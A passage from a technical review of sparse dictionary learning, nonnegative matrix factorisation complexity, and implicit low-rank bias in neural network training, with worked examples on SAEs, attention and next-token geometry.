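Sun and Huang's global result covers random codes in which every set of atoms is equally likely. Text violates this assumption because features for a language or a topic tend to appear together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction can't separate two features that always co-occur. Recovery may still be possible when the correlation is weaker. Dorrell derived a necessary condition for sparse dictionaries with nonnegative codes by asking when a small change to one atom's activity would lower the loss. If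 two atoms point in similar directions, the condition requires some inputs on which both are off or nearly off. If they point in opposing directions, it requires some inputs on which the first is off and the second is on. Correlated features can satisfy this condition as long as they sometimes occur separately.

An optimal dictionary can't contain a hierarchy of features. If "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, the condition forces their two atoms to have the same direction, so the dictionary never contains both features, even if the network does. It may instead have one atom for labradors and another for all other dogs. Dorrell tested a GPT-2 SAE on the kind of text it was trained on and found no violations of the condition among 14 million pairs of atoms. The same SAE did violate it on French, German and code, often because one atom was active only when another was. The absence of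 hierarchies from an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

Dense features conflict with scattering, which requires each feature to be exactly zero on some inputs. Dorrell discusses SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 in which some atoms are active on 10 to 50% of tokens and come in opposite pairs. These pairs disappear if the code is allowed to be negative. For a single variable and a small penalty, he shows that the best nonnegative code uses one atom if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, and an opposite pair otherwise. Two such atoms may therefore be two halves of one dense feature.

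Noise affects nearly every guarantee. A single noisy input outside the true cone makes the narrowest cone too wide, and even when an exact code is unique, many other codes may fit almost as well once errors are allowed. Nelson and colleagues proved that if two SAEs both reconstruct well, satisfy the paper's restricted isometry condition, and have sufficiently varied combinations of active atoms, then their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Their standard SAE on Pythia had a squared error of about 17% of the squared length of its inputs, and the theorem gives no figure for how far two dictionaries can differ at that level.

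## Which of these problems can be solved efficiently?

A proof that the data determine the factors doesn't provide a way to compute them. For instance, minimising the volume of the dictionary identifies the factors of well-scattered data, but *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* lists this minimisation as NP-hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an NP-hard problem can still have large classes of easy instances, and gradient descent may do well on many of the others.

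### Nonnegative factorisation in the worst case

Vavasis showed in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* (2007) that exact nonnegative factorisation is NP-hard, even when the number of atoms equals the rank of the matrix, and that it is equivalent to a geometric problem. For a nonnegative matrix of rank 3, the data can be rescaled to points in a plane, inside a polygon whose edges mark where an entry would turn negative. Three nonnegative atoms with nonnegative codes can reproduce the matrix exactly if some triangle fits inside the polygon and contains all the points. For higher ranks, the problem is of the same kind but in higher dimensions.

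Several later papers call the problem NP-complete, which would also require every solvable instance to have a short solution that a computer can check quickly. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) points out that Vavasis left open whether this holds. It also proves that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is probably harder than any NP-complete problem.

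If the number of atoms $r$ is fixed, however, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the matrix, using an algorithm from *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011). When $r$ equals the rank, the code is a linear transformation of the data's columns and the dictionary is a linear transformation of its rows. Two $r\times r$ matrices therefore determine the factorisation, and the algorithm has to decide whether their $2r^2$ entries can satisfy a set of polynomial inequalities. Moitra later reduced the running time in general to $(dN)^{O(r^2)}$, which is still impractical. *Conic-Optimization Based Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) estimates about $7\times10^{10}$ operations for a $4\times4$ matrix with three atoms, and $2\times10^{22}$ for a $5\times5$ matrix with four.

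Finding the best approximation is harder than finding an exact factorisation. It is easy with one atom, because the leading singular vectors of a nonnegative matrix can be chosen nonnegative. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard with two. Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof a month earlier. Vandaele encodes a graph in a matrix and adds one row and one column of very large entries, which take up one of the two atoms. The other atom must fit a remainder that is positive where an edge joins two vertices and negative where none does. The error is smallest when this atom concentrates on the largest group of vertices that are all joined to each other, so the smallest possible error gives the size of this group, which is NP-hard to compute.

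| Problem | Fixed number of atoms | Any number of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, both factors nonnegative | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Best approximation of a nonnegative matrix, both factors nonnegative | Polynomial for one atom, NP-hard for two | NP-hard |
| Best approximation of a mixed-sign matrix, both factors nonnegative | NP-hard for one atom | NP-hard |
| Best approximation, only the code nonnegative | NP-hard for one atom | NP-hard |

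The last row is semi-nonnegative factorisation, the version that suits activations. Gillis and Kumar proved in 2014 that it is hard, but they also showed that allowing one extra atom makes it much easier. Their construction takes the $k$ atoms of the best rank-$k$ approximation and adds $w_0=-\sum_j w_j$. If an input has negative code entries, the construction raises all $k$ entries by $t$, the size of the most negative one, and gives $w_0$ strength $t$. These additions cancel, so $k+1$ atoms with a nonnegative code reconstruct the data as well as $k$ principal components do. Reconstruction with a nonnegative code is therefore easy, but these atoms are as arbitrary as the principal components, and finding the right ones is still difficult.

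### A lower bound that has lost its support

Arora and colleagues also gave evidence that the number of atoms $r$ has to appear in the exponent of the running time. They proved that if some algorithm solves exact nonnegative factorisation in time $(dN)^{o(r)}$, where $o(r)$ is anything that grows more slowly than $r$, then 3-SAT with $n$ variables can be solved in time $2^{o(n)}$. (3-SAT asks whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true.) If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, 3-SAT can't be solved that quickly, so no algorithm solves exact nonnegative factorisation in time $(dN)^{o(r)}$.

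That hypothesis is false. OpenAI released a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published another later that month (Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*). The running time is $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The theorem of Arora and colleagues is still correct, but it no longer rules anything out, because its conclusion is now known to be true. NP-hardness is unaffected because the new algorithms are far from polynomial.

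A slightly weaker bound may still hold. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only running times of the form $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for formulas of length $L$. The paper shows that many lower bounds still hold under this assumption with a slightly smaller exponent. Nonnegative factorisation isn't among its examples, but the same approach would probably rule out running times of $(dN)^{r^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$.

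The refutation doesn't provide a faster factorisation algorithm either. Arora and colleagues translate formulas into matrices, but a speed-up would require translating matrices compactly into formulas. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) describes the same obstacle for a graph problem and a way around it. In any case, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type give no speed-up on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

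### Separable data

Arora and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for nonnegative factorisation under a nontrivial condition on the data. The condition is separability, meaning that each feature occurs alone on at least one input. Every atom is then a rescaled column of $X$, and the algorithm only has to find out which ones:

1. Rescale every column to sum to 1 and delete duplicates. Each column is now a weighted average of the atoms.
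2. For each column, use a linear program to test whether it is a weighted average of the other columns.
3. Keep the columns that fail this test. These are the atoms, because a mixture always passes and a corner of the data never does.
4. With the dictionary fixed, find the code by nonnegative least squares, which is convex.

Activations have both positive and negative entries, so step 1 doesn't apply directly, but step 2 also works with nonnegative combinations instead of averages. Suppose the inputs are $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ and their sum, $(1.6,0.8)$. The third is a nonnegative combination of the first two. The first is not a nonnegative combination of the others, since both have a positive second coordinate, and neither is the second, since it has the steepest slope. Step 2 therefore returns the first two inputs, which are the true features.

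The problem can still be solved in polynomial time when the noise is small, as *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020) notes. Solving the $N$ linear programs is slow for large $N$, but a greedy method can replace them if the atoms are linearly independent. It picks the longest rescaled column, removes that column's direction from all columns, and repeats. Each round finds an atom because the point of a convex shape farthest from the origin is always a corner. Finding $r$ atoms takes on the order of $dNr$ operations, and Gillis and Vavasis proved in 2012 that the method also works with small noise. Its running time is manageable for language-model activations, but they probably don't satisfy separability.

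### Low-rank problems without bad local minima

Low-rank recovery is also non-convex when written in terms of $W$ and $Z$, yet local search often solves it. The smallest example is fitting the number 1 by a product $wz$, minimising $\frac12(1-wz)^2$. The gradient is zero at $w=z=0$, where the loss is $\frac12$, but this point is a saddle because moving both numbers in the same direction lowers the loss. Every local minimum has $wz=1$. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that PCA, written as a linear autoencoder, also has saddles but no local minima worse than the global minimum.

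Burer and Monteiro made this into a general method in 2003. A semidefinite program optimises over a large matrix $M$ with no negative eigenvalues. Burer and Monteiro write $M=\Gamma\Gamma^\top$, where $\Gamma$ has only a few columns, and optimise over $\Gamma$ instead. For a nuclear-norm problem, $\Gamma$ is $W$ stacked on top of $Z^\top$, so $WZ$ is one block of $M$. If the objective is convex and twice differentiable in $M$, any local minimum $\Gamma$ with linearly dependent columns is global. In *Structured Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2017), Haeffele and Vidal describe this result and their extension of it to some non-differentiable penalties. For semidefinite programs with a smooth feasible set and $p$ linear constraints, Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira proved in 2016 that about $\sqrt{2p}$ columns are almost always enough to exclude local minima that are not global.

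For low-rank sensing, the condition is again a restricted isometry property, meaning that the measurements preserve the squared size of every matrix of low enough rank to within a factor $1\pm\delta$. Zhang proved in 2021 that if $\delta<1/2$, the factored problem has no bad local minima for symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. This threshold is sharp, because Zhang, Josz and colleagues had built an example in 2018 with $\delta=1/2$ on which stochastic gradient descent failed from 12% of random starting points. If the factor has four times as many columns as the true rank, $\delta<2/3$ is enough.

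For missing entries, Ge, Lee and Ma proved a similar result in 2016. It requires the matrix to be incoherent and the observed positions to be random. The number of observed entries must be on the order of $n$ times a polynomial in the rank, the coherence and the spread of the singular values, up to logarithmic factors. The objective also needs a penalty that stops any row of the factor from growing too large. The conditions on the matrix and the observations are much the same as for the nuclear norm, so the factored method saves computing time but doesn't make recovery possible from worse data.

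### Why sparse dictionaries are harder

Even with a known dictionary, finding the sparsest code is NP-hard. Natarajan proved this in 1995 by reduction from a covering problem. Given $3q$ items and a list of three-item sets, make each set an atom with ones at its three items and zeros elsewhere, and let the activation be all ones. Each atom has three nonzero entries, so any exact code needs at least $q$ atoms. A code with $q$ atoms exists only if some of the sets cover every item exactly once, and deciding whether they can is NP-complete. Tillmann proved in 2015 that learning the dictionary is also NP-hard, and that even approximating the best sparsity is hard.

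With the $\ell_1$ penalty, the problem is convex in the code if the dictionary is fixed, and the reconstruction error is convex in the dictionary if the code is fixed. One approach is therefore to alternate between optimizing the code and optimizing the dictionary. But a code and dictionary that neither step can improve may still be far from optimal.

The SAE loss with no bias, a nonnegative code and $\lambda=0.2$ has a bad local minimum even in the two-feature example, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. At this minimum, one unit-length atom lies along $(2,1)$, halfway between the features, and the other points in the opposite direction. The first atom is active on both inputs at strength 0.794. The second is never active, and turning it slightly doesn't change that. Neither updating the code nor updating the dictionary lowers the loss, which is 0.369 per input, compared with 0.19 for the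 true atoms.

Theorems about alternating minimisation avoid such traps by assuming a good start. Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra proved in 2015 that a simple version converges quickly under these conditions:

- The number of atoms $m$ is at most a constant multiple of $d$, and their inner products are at most $\mu/\sqrt d$.
- At most on the order of $\sqrt d/(\mu\log d)$ atoms are active on each input, in random combinations with random signs.
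- Each starting atom is within a distance on the order of $1/\log d$ of a true one.

Each round takes time proportional to $md$ times the number of inputs, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it is small. A separate polynomial-time procedure finds the starting atoms by looking for pairs of inputs that share a feature. For a 768-dimensional layer, $\sqrt d/\log d$ is about 4, well below the 40 active atoms in the Pythia SAEs discussed earlier, although the theorem does not specify its constants. Features that are only positive also violate the assumption of random signs.

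Sum-of-squares methods allow denser codes. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2015) start from the average of $(u^\top x)^4$, or a higher even power, over the data. If codes are sparse and their signs random, this average is large mainly when $u$ is close to an atom. Maximising it over unit vectors is not convex, so they replace the products of $u$'s coordinates with the entries of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. The result is a semidefinite program, which becomes tighter and larger as the power increases. If a fraction $\tau$ of the atoms is active and $m$ is at most a constant multiple of $d$, the method finds every atom to any fixed accuracy in time

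$$m^{O(\log m/\log(1/\tau))}.$$

The running time is polynomial if $\tau$ shrinks like a power of $1/m$. In 2016, Ma, Shi and Steurer gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where $\tau$ is a small constant.

Complete dictionaries, which have as many linearly independent atoms as dimensions, are easier to recover. Every row of the code is then a weighted sum of the rows of $X$, so an algorithm can look for one sparse row at a time. Sun, Qu and Wright proved in 2015 that a smooth version of this search has no bad local minima for random codes, even if a constant fraction of the atoms is active. With superposition, the rows of the code are generally no longer weighted sums of the rows of $X$, so this approach fails.

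### Certifying a local solution

Even without a guarantee in advance, it is sometimes possible to prove afterwards that a solution is globally optimal. Haeffele and Vidal consider

$$\min_{W,Z}\ \tfrac12\|X-WZ\|_F^2+\tau\sum_j\theta(w_j,z_j),$$

where $\theta$ is a cost for each atom and its code row, such as the product of two norms. It has to quadruple when both are doubled. Their theorem is that a local minimum is global if some atom and its code row are both entirely zero.

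The proof uses the zero pair to test every possible new atom. Replace the pair by $\sqrt\varepsilon\,w$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon\,z$ for any $w$ and $z$. To first order in $\varepsilon$, this lowers the error by $\varepsilon\,w^\top Ez$, where $E=X-WZ$ is the residual, and raises the penalty by $\varepsilon\tau\,\theta(w,z)$. At a local minimum the loss can't fall, so

$$w^\top Ez\ \le\ \tau\,\theta(w,z)\quad\text{for all } w \text{ and } z.$$

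This, together with the fact that rescaling the existing atoms doesn't help, is exactly the condition for a global minimum of the convex problem with unlimited atoms.

The theorem doesn't apply to the bad local minimum above because its unused atom is not zero. Without the unit-length rule, and with the penalty $\|w_j\|_2\|z_j\|_1$, shrinking this atom to zero leaves the objective unchanged. The atom can then grow back in a useful direction. Haeffele and Vidal's general algorithm works this way. It runs local descent, appends a zero pair if there isn't one, and repeats, with at most $dN+1$ atoms unless it started with more. But gradient descent may stop at a saddle, where the theorem doesn't apply.

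In practice this may matter little. Haeffele and Vidal tried local search on a simulated video of neural activity, with a penalty that also favoured smooth regions. They started one run from an identity matrix and another from 50 random columns. Both runs recovered the 19 true regions, and their final losses differed by less than 0.004%.

One can also check the inequality directly, without a zero pair. For the nuclear norm, it holds if the largest singular value of $E$ is at most $\tau$. Take a matrix with singular values 5, 2 and 0.5, and $\tau=1$. The best solution with one atom has a single nonzero singular value, 4, and leaves a residual with singular values 2, 1 and 0.5. Since 2 is greater than 1, the solution is not globally optimal, and the singular vectors for 2 give the atom to add. With that atom included, the largest residual singular value is 1, so the new solution satisfies the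 inequality. Haeffele and Vidal also bound how far a solution that fails the check is from the optimum. For the one-atom solution, the basic bound is 5 and the true gap is 0.5.

The difficulty of the check depends on the penalty. If the code must be nonnegative and both norms are $\ell_2$, the check requires maximising $\|Ez\|$ over nonnegative unit vectors $z$. This is NP-hard for the same reason that semi-nonnegative factorisation with one atom is.

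The check is easy for the SAE penalty because the most useful new atom is active on a single input and points along that input's residual. Dorrell derived the resulting test for a code that can take any nonnegative values. With the loss used here, a locally optimal solution is global if no input's residual is longer than $\lambda/2$. (Dorrell writes the penalty as $2\lambda\|z\|_1$, so his limit is $\lambda$.) In the two-feature example, the limit is 0.1. The bad local minimum fails the test because its residuals have length 0.458, and the true atoms pass because theirs have length exactly 0.1.

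However, the true features can also fail the test. If they lie along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and sometimes occur together, the residual of $(1,1)$ is $(0.1,0.1)$, with length 0.141, so adding a third atom along $(1,1)$ would lower the loss. The test certifies the best dictionary of unlimited width, which may be a copy of the data.

Real SAEs are far from passing this test. Based on Dorrell's figures for a GPT-2 SAE with 24,576 atoms, the limit is about 3% of an activation's distance from the mean. The SAE leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so a typical residual is about 37% of that distance, or 12 times the limit. More atoms would therefore lower the loss if the code could be chosen freely. Neither certificate can establish whether this SAE is the best possible *for its width*.

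### What the computations cost

Dorrell tested that SAE on 65,024 tokens from a 768-dimensional layer. The main computational requirements for an activation matrix of this size are roughly as follows, at 8 bytes per number.

| Computation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Full SVD | $4\times10^{10}$ multiplications, times a small constant |
| One iteration of a truncated SVD, rank 50 | $2.5\times10^9$ multiplications |
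| Factored matrix completion, rank 50 | 3.3 million unknowns, 26 MB (the full matrix has 50 million entries, 400 MB) |
| Similarity matrix in the sparse-coding relaxation | 4.2 billion entries, 34 GB |
| Smallest sum-of-squares matrix, fourth powers | 87 billion entries, 700 GB |
| Standard semidefinite solver for matrix completion, 10% of entries observed | A linear system with $2.5\times10^{13}$ coefficients, 200 TB |

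The SVD is therefore not an obstacle at this scale. Even a few hundred rounds of singular-value soft-thresholding, with one SVD each, need about $10^{13}$ multiplications, which a single GPU can do in minutes. Storing the activations for ten million tokens from a 4,096-dimensional layer would take 164 GB at 4 bytes per number, but PCA needs only the $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ second-moment matrix, which takes 67 MB and can be summed batch by batch. Forming this matrix squares the singular values, so the weakest directions lose precision. Randomised methods avoid the squaring by multiplying $X$ by a few random vectors and computing a small SVD of the result.

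General-purpose semidefinite solvers are impractical at these sizes, and the usual substitute is gradient descent on a factored version of the problem. The landscape results and the singular-value check make this fairly safe for low-rank recovery, but sparse dictionaries have no comparable safeguard. One training pass of a 24,576-atom SAE over the 65,024 tokens takes about $7\times10^{12}$ multiplications, some 200 times as many as the SVD, with no guarantee that the result is close to the best dictionary of its width.

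## Does training itself favour a small nuclear norm?

The methods described so far add the nuclear norm to a problem about a trained network. But training can also penalise a nuclear norm even when the loss doesn't include one, which would give a reason to expect low-rank structure. The evidence comes mostly from small networks and idealised training, and much of it concerns weights rather than activations.

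### Weight decay on a product

Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. Suppose the loss $\ell$ depends on two weight matrices only through their product $M=B_2B_1$, as it does when one linear layer follows another. The factored form of the nuclear norm then gives

$$\min_{B_1,B_2}\ \ell(B_2B_1)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|B_1\|_F^2+\|B_2\|_F^2\right)\;=\;\min_{\mathrm{rank}(M)\le h}\ \ell(M)+\lambda\|M\|_*,$$

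where $h$ is the width between the two layers. If $h$ is at least the smaller dimension of $M$, the rank limit has no effect, and the problem on the right is convex whenever $\ell$ is. At the minimum, $B_1$ has the same rank as $M$, so the activation matrix between the two layers has at most that rank too.

A product of $P$ matrices has a stronger bias. The smallest possible average of their squared sizes is $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/P}$, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the product. As $P$ grows, every nonzero singular value contributes close to 1, so the sum approaches the rank. Compare a matrix with singular values 3 and 0 to one with singular values 1 and 1:

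| Matrices in the product | Penalty for (3, 0) | Penalty for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 (nuclear norm) | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 2 |

The rank-one matrix is cheaper only from four matrices on. For three or more, however, the penalty is no longer convex in $M$.

### Linear layers in a ReLU network

Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index*, extended this to networks with one nonlinear layer,

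$$f(x)=a^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(B_{L-1}\cdots B_1x+b)+c.$$

If the widths are unlimited, extra linear layers don't change which functions the network can compute. They only change how much weight decay charges for each function. With $L$ layers in total and no penalty on the biases, the cost of $f$ is

$$R_L(f)=\inf\ \tfrac1L\|a\|_2^2+\tfrac{L-1}{L}\sum_i\sigma_i(M)^{2/(L-1)},$$

taken over all ways of writing $f$ as $a^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b)+c$. For $L=2$ the second term is half the sum of squared entries of $M$, and for $L=3$ it is two-thirds of the nuclear norm.

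A low-rank $M$ means that $f$ depends on only a few directions in its input. Parkinson and colleagues measure this by the *index rank* of $f$, which is the rank of the matrix

$$C_f=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\right].$$

For instance, $|x_1+x_2|$ uses both inputs, but its gradient is always a multiple of $(1,1)$, so its index rank is 1. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ has index rank 2. Index rank depends on how the function varies rather than how the inputs vary, so PCA on the inputs may find quite different directions.

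For a function of index rank $r$, Parkinson and colleagues proved that

$$R_2(f)^{2/L}\ \le\ R_L(f)\ \le\ r^{(L-2)/L}\,R_2(f)^{2/L}.$$

The cost tends to the index rank itself as $L$ grows. When $r=1$ the two bounds coincide, which makes examples easy to work out.

One example from the paper has three training points. The origin has label 0, and the unit vectors at 20 and 160 degrees have label 1. The function $|x_1|/0.94$ fits all three points with index rank 1. A sum of two ReLU units, one pointing along each of the two unit vectors, also fits them, with index rank 2. Without an extra linear layer, the weight-decay penalty is 2.13 for the first function and 2 for the second, so weight decay favours the one with the higher index rank. With one extra linear layer, the penalties are 1.65 and 1.87 (the second figure is for those two units, with their weights scaled to minimise the penalty),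 so weight decay favours the function with index rank 1.

Too many linear layers can favour a function that is too simple. Parkinson and colleagues drew 32 samples from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and found a function of index rank 1 that fits them all, with a two-layer cost of about 287.5. The true function, in its usual two-unit form, has a cost of 2 at every depth. With $L$ layers, the cost of the rank-1 function is $287.5^{2/L}$, which drops below 2 at 17 layers. Their experiments used at most nine layers and never produced a network whose index rank was too low.

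Those experiments used 20-dimensional inputs and true functions of index rank 1, 2 or 5. The researchers chose the depth and the strength of weight decay on separate validation data. Networks with extra linear layers needed fewer samples than ordinary two-layer networks to reach a low test error, including on inputs from a wider range than the training data. The smaller singular values of the square root of $C_f$ were often many orders of magnitude lower in the networks with extra layers. With a little label noise and a well-chosen depth, the number of singular values above $10^{-3}$ almost always equalled the true index rank.

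The theorems cover only global or nearly global minima of the regularised loss, and they don't extend to networks with several nonlinear layers. When Parkinson and colleagues added ReLU layers instead of linear ones, the networks showed no comparable bias towards few directions and did not generalise better.

### Keys and queries in attention

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, contains a product of two matrices by design. For a query vector $z$, it gives token $x_t$ the score $x_t^\top KQ^\top z$, where $K$ and $Q$ are the key and query matrices. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens. The output depends on $K$ and $Q$ only through their product $M=KQ^\top$, so one could train $M$ directly, but in practice developers train $K$ and $Q$ as separate matrices.

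Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, showed that this choice affects which solution training prefers. They studied a single attention layer for binary classification, followed by a fixed linear readout. For each input, one token gives the best prediction if it receives all the weight. A softmax can only approach that limit as its scores grow without bound, so the weights grow forever and the question is which direction they grow in. The candidates are the solutions of

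$$\min_M\ \|M\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad (x_{\text{best}}-x_t)^\top Mz\ \ge\ 1$$

for every input and every other token $x_t$. This is a max-margin problem, like the one that defines a support vector machine. If $M$ is trained directly, the norm is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). With separate keys and queries, it is the nuclear norm.

A small case shows the difference. Suppose that for the query $(1,0)$ the best token exceeds two others by $(0.5,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and for the query $(0,1)$ it exceeds another by $(1,0)$. The constraints are then $M_{11}\ge2$, $M_{21}\ge1$ and $M_{12}\ge1$, with no constraint on the last entry. The two solutions are

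$$\text{Frobenius: }\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{nuclear: }\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The minimum-Frobenius-norm solution has rank 2, and the minimum-nuclear-norm solution has rank 1. This is the same completion problem that minimizing the nuclear norm solved correctly earlier, except that the constraints now come from the training data.

The theorem assumes a smooth, strictly decreasing loss, a unique best token for each input, and some $M$ that satisfies all the constraints. Such an $M$ exists for almost all datasets if the dimension is at least the number of inputs and at least the number of tokens per input minus one. The problem is convex if the keys have at least as many dimensions as the tokens.

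Tarzanagh and colleagues proved their theorem for the *regularisation path*, the best solutions under a limit on the size of the weights as that limit grows to infinity. They did not prove that gradient descent on $K$ and $Q$ finds the nuclear-norm solution. Their only evidence for this was experiments on small random problems, in which the weights moved towards that solution. Gradient descent on $M$ can provably settle on a locally best choice of tokens instead of the globally best one. They also proved that neither solution can have a rank above the number of training inputs, so a low rank on a tiny dataset is weak evidence for a nuclear-norm bias.

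Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, analysed the training path itself. They used gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and an exponential loss. Their main result restricts $K$ and $Q$ to be diagonal, so the nuclear norm of the product is just the sum of the absolute values of its diagonal entries. If the direction of the weights converges, it converges to a global solution of the nuclear-norm problem among diagonal matrices. The result needs several further assumptions:

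- A solution exists, each input has a unique best token, and all its other tokens are equally bad.
- The initial loss is already fairly small.
- The product starts at zero, but no coordinate is zero in both $K$ and $Q$.
- The keys have at least as many dimensions as the tokens.

The product form makes each entry's growth depend on its current size. If we write the diagonal of $KQ^\top$ as a difference of two squares, the updates become multiplications. If the data give one entry a slight advantage, that advantage therefore grows exponentially, which leaves the normalised product sparse.

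Sheen and colleagues extended the result to general matrices, but under assumptions that nearly determine the answer. The best tokens of different inputs must be orthogonal, and so must the queries. Each query must be parallel to its best token, and the other tokens must come in mirror-image pairs around that direction. The initial $K$ and $Q$ must have singular vectors along these directions. Each input then constrains only its own singular value, and the resulting solution has the smallest Frobenius norm as well as the smallest nuclear norm. The general theorem therefore can't show which norm gradient flow favours, and the evidence from gradient flow for a nuclear-norm bias in particular comes from the diagonal case.

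### Which words can follow which contexts

A language model's last step is also a product. It multiplies the last layer's activation vector by a matrix $E$ with one row per word, which gives each word a score called a logit. If $H$ is the matrix whose columns are these activation vectors, one per distinct context, then the matrix of logits is $M=EH$.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, simplified the network by letting every column of $H$ take any value, as if the layers below could produce whatever vector was most useful. Weight decay on $E$ and $H$ then becomes a nuclear norm on $M$. They proved that if the activations have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, then as weight decay goes to zero the logits grow without bound and their direction approaches a solution of

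$$\min_M\ \|M\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad M_{ij}=M_{kj},\quad M_{ij}\ge M_{lj}+1,$$

for all words $i$ and $k$ that follow context $j$ in the training data and every word $l$ that doesn't. Word frequencies don't appear in this problem. A separate part of the logits, which stays finite, encodes them. As a result, two contexts with the same set of possible next words end up with activations in the same direction, even if the words have different probabilities.

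The solution is often close to a matrix that anyone can compute from the text. Let $S$ be the support matrix, with a 1 where a word follows a context and a 0 elsewhere. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred support matrix $\tilde S$. Here is a small example with contexts of the form "the organism that ... is a":

| | has legs | has leaves | barks | meows | grows acorns | has thorns |
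|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular values of $\tilde S$ are 1.73, 1 and 1. The leading word direction is $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$, which separates animals from plants. We can take the other two to be dog versus cat and oak versus rose, but any rotation of these two is equally valid because their singular values are equal.

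Under a test from Zhao and colleagues, $\tilde S=U\Sigma V^\top$ is an exact solution if $UV^\top$ is negative wherever $S$ is 0. In this example those entries are all $-0.144$, $-0.289$ or $-0.356$, so $\tilde S$ passes. The predicted embeddings of dog and cat have a cosine of $-0.07$, compared with $-0.46$ for dog and oak, because the two animals share the context "has legs".

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) interprets the singular vectors of $\tilde S$ as concepts. Each concept assigns every word and every context a positive or negative strength. The paper argues that training learns the concepts with the largest singular values first. With squared error and a small initialisation aligned with the singular vectors, a concept with singular value $\sigma$ appears at a time proportional to $1/\sigma$. In the example, the split between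 animals and plants would appear in 58% of the time the finer distinctions need.

The argument mixes theorems with approximations:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Weight decay on $E$ and $H$ is a nuclear norm on $M$ | Proved for freely chosen activations |
| The logits approach the max-margin direction | Proved as weight decay vanishes, with at least as many dimensions as words |
| Gradient descent reaches the same direction | Heuristic, with support from small experiments |
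| $\tilde S$ is that direction | Proved for symmetric data or if the test passes, otherwise an approximation |
| Larger singular values come first | Proved for squared error with an aligned start, observed for the usual cross-entropy loss |
| Singular vectors are meaningful concepts | An interpretation |

Transformers matched the predicted geometry in small tests. Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer, 128-dimensional transformer on simplified children's stories with 104 distinct words and about 400 distinct contexts until the loss was within about $10^{-4}$ of its lowest possible value. Heat maps of the similarities between words and between contexts closely resembled the predictions. In an experiment by Zhao and Thrampoulidis, a two-layer transformer separated animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer categories, such as what lives in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

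The evidence for meaningful concepts is weaker. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built support matrices with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from two text collections. They found that single singular vectors usually had no clear meaning, so they grouped words by their pattern of signs on the leading five to seven vectors. Five vectors give 32 possible patterns and seven give 128. Only some of the groups were recognisable, such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. They chose the number of vectors partly to make the groups easier to interpret, and presented the results as word clouds, without scores. For GPT-2 they used the singular vectors of the model's own word embeddings because $\tilde S$ took too much computation, so this experiment doesn't test whether those vectors agree with the singular vectors of $\tilde S$.

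### Structure that appears early and fades

Most long contexts occur only once in a training set, so they have only one next word. If every word follows equally many contexts, all the nonzero singular values of $\tilde S$ are equal and no concept stands out. The theory then predicts *neural collapse*, in which contexts with the same next word share one activation vector and the vectors for different words are all equally far apart. Contexts followed by "dog" would be no closer to those followed by "cat" than to those followed by "oak", yet language models do learn such similarities.

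*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) found that the similarities can appear early in training and fade later. Its simplest artificial language combined two colours and four shapes into eight labels. Each of the 800 training examples contained a unique identifier, a variant of a colour and a variant of a shape, and had exactly one correct label. The labels did not indicate that a red circle has anything in common with a red square.

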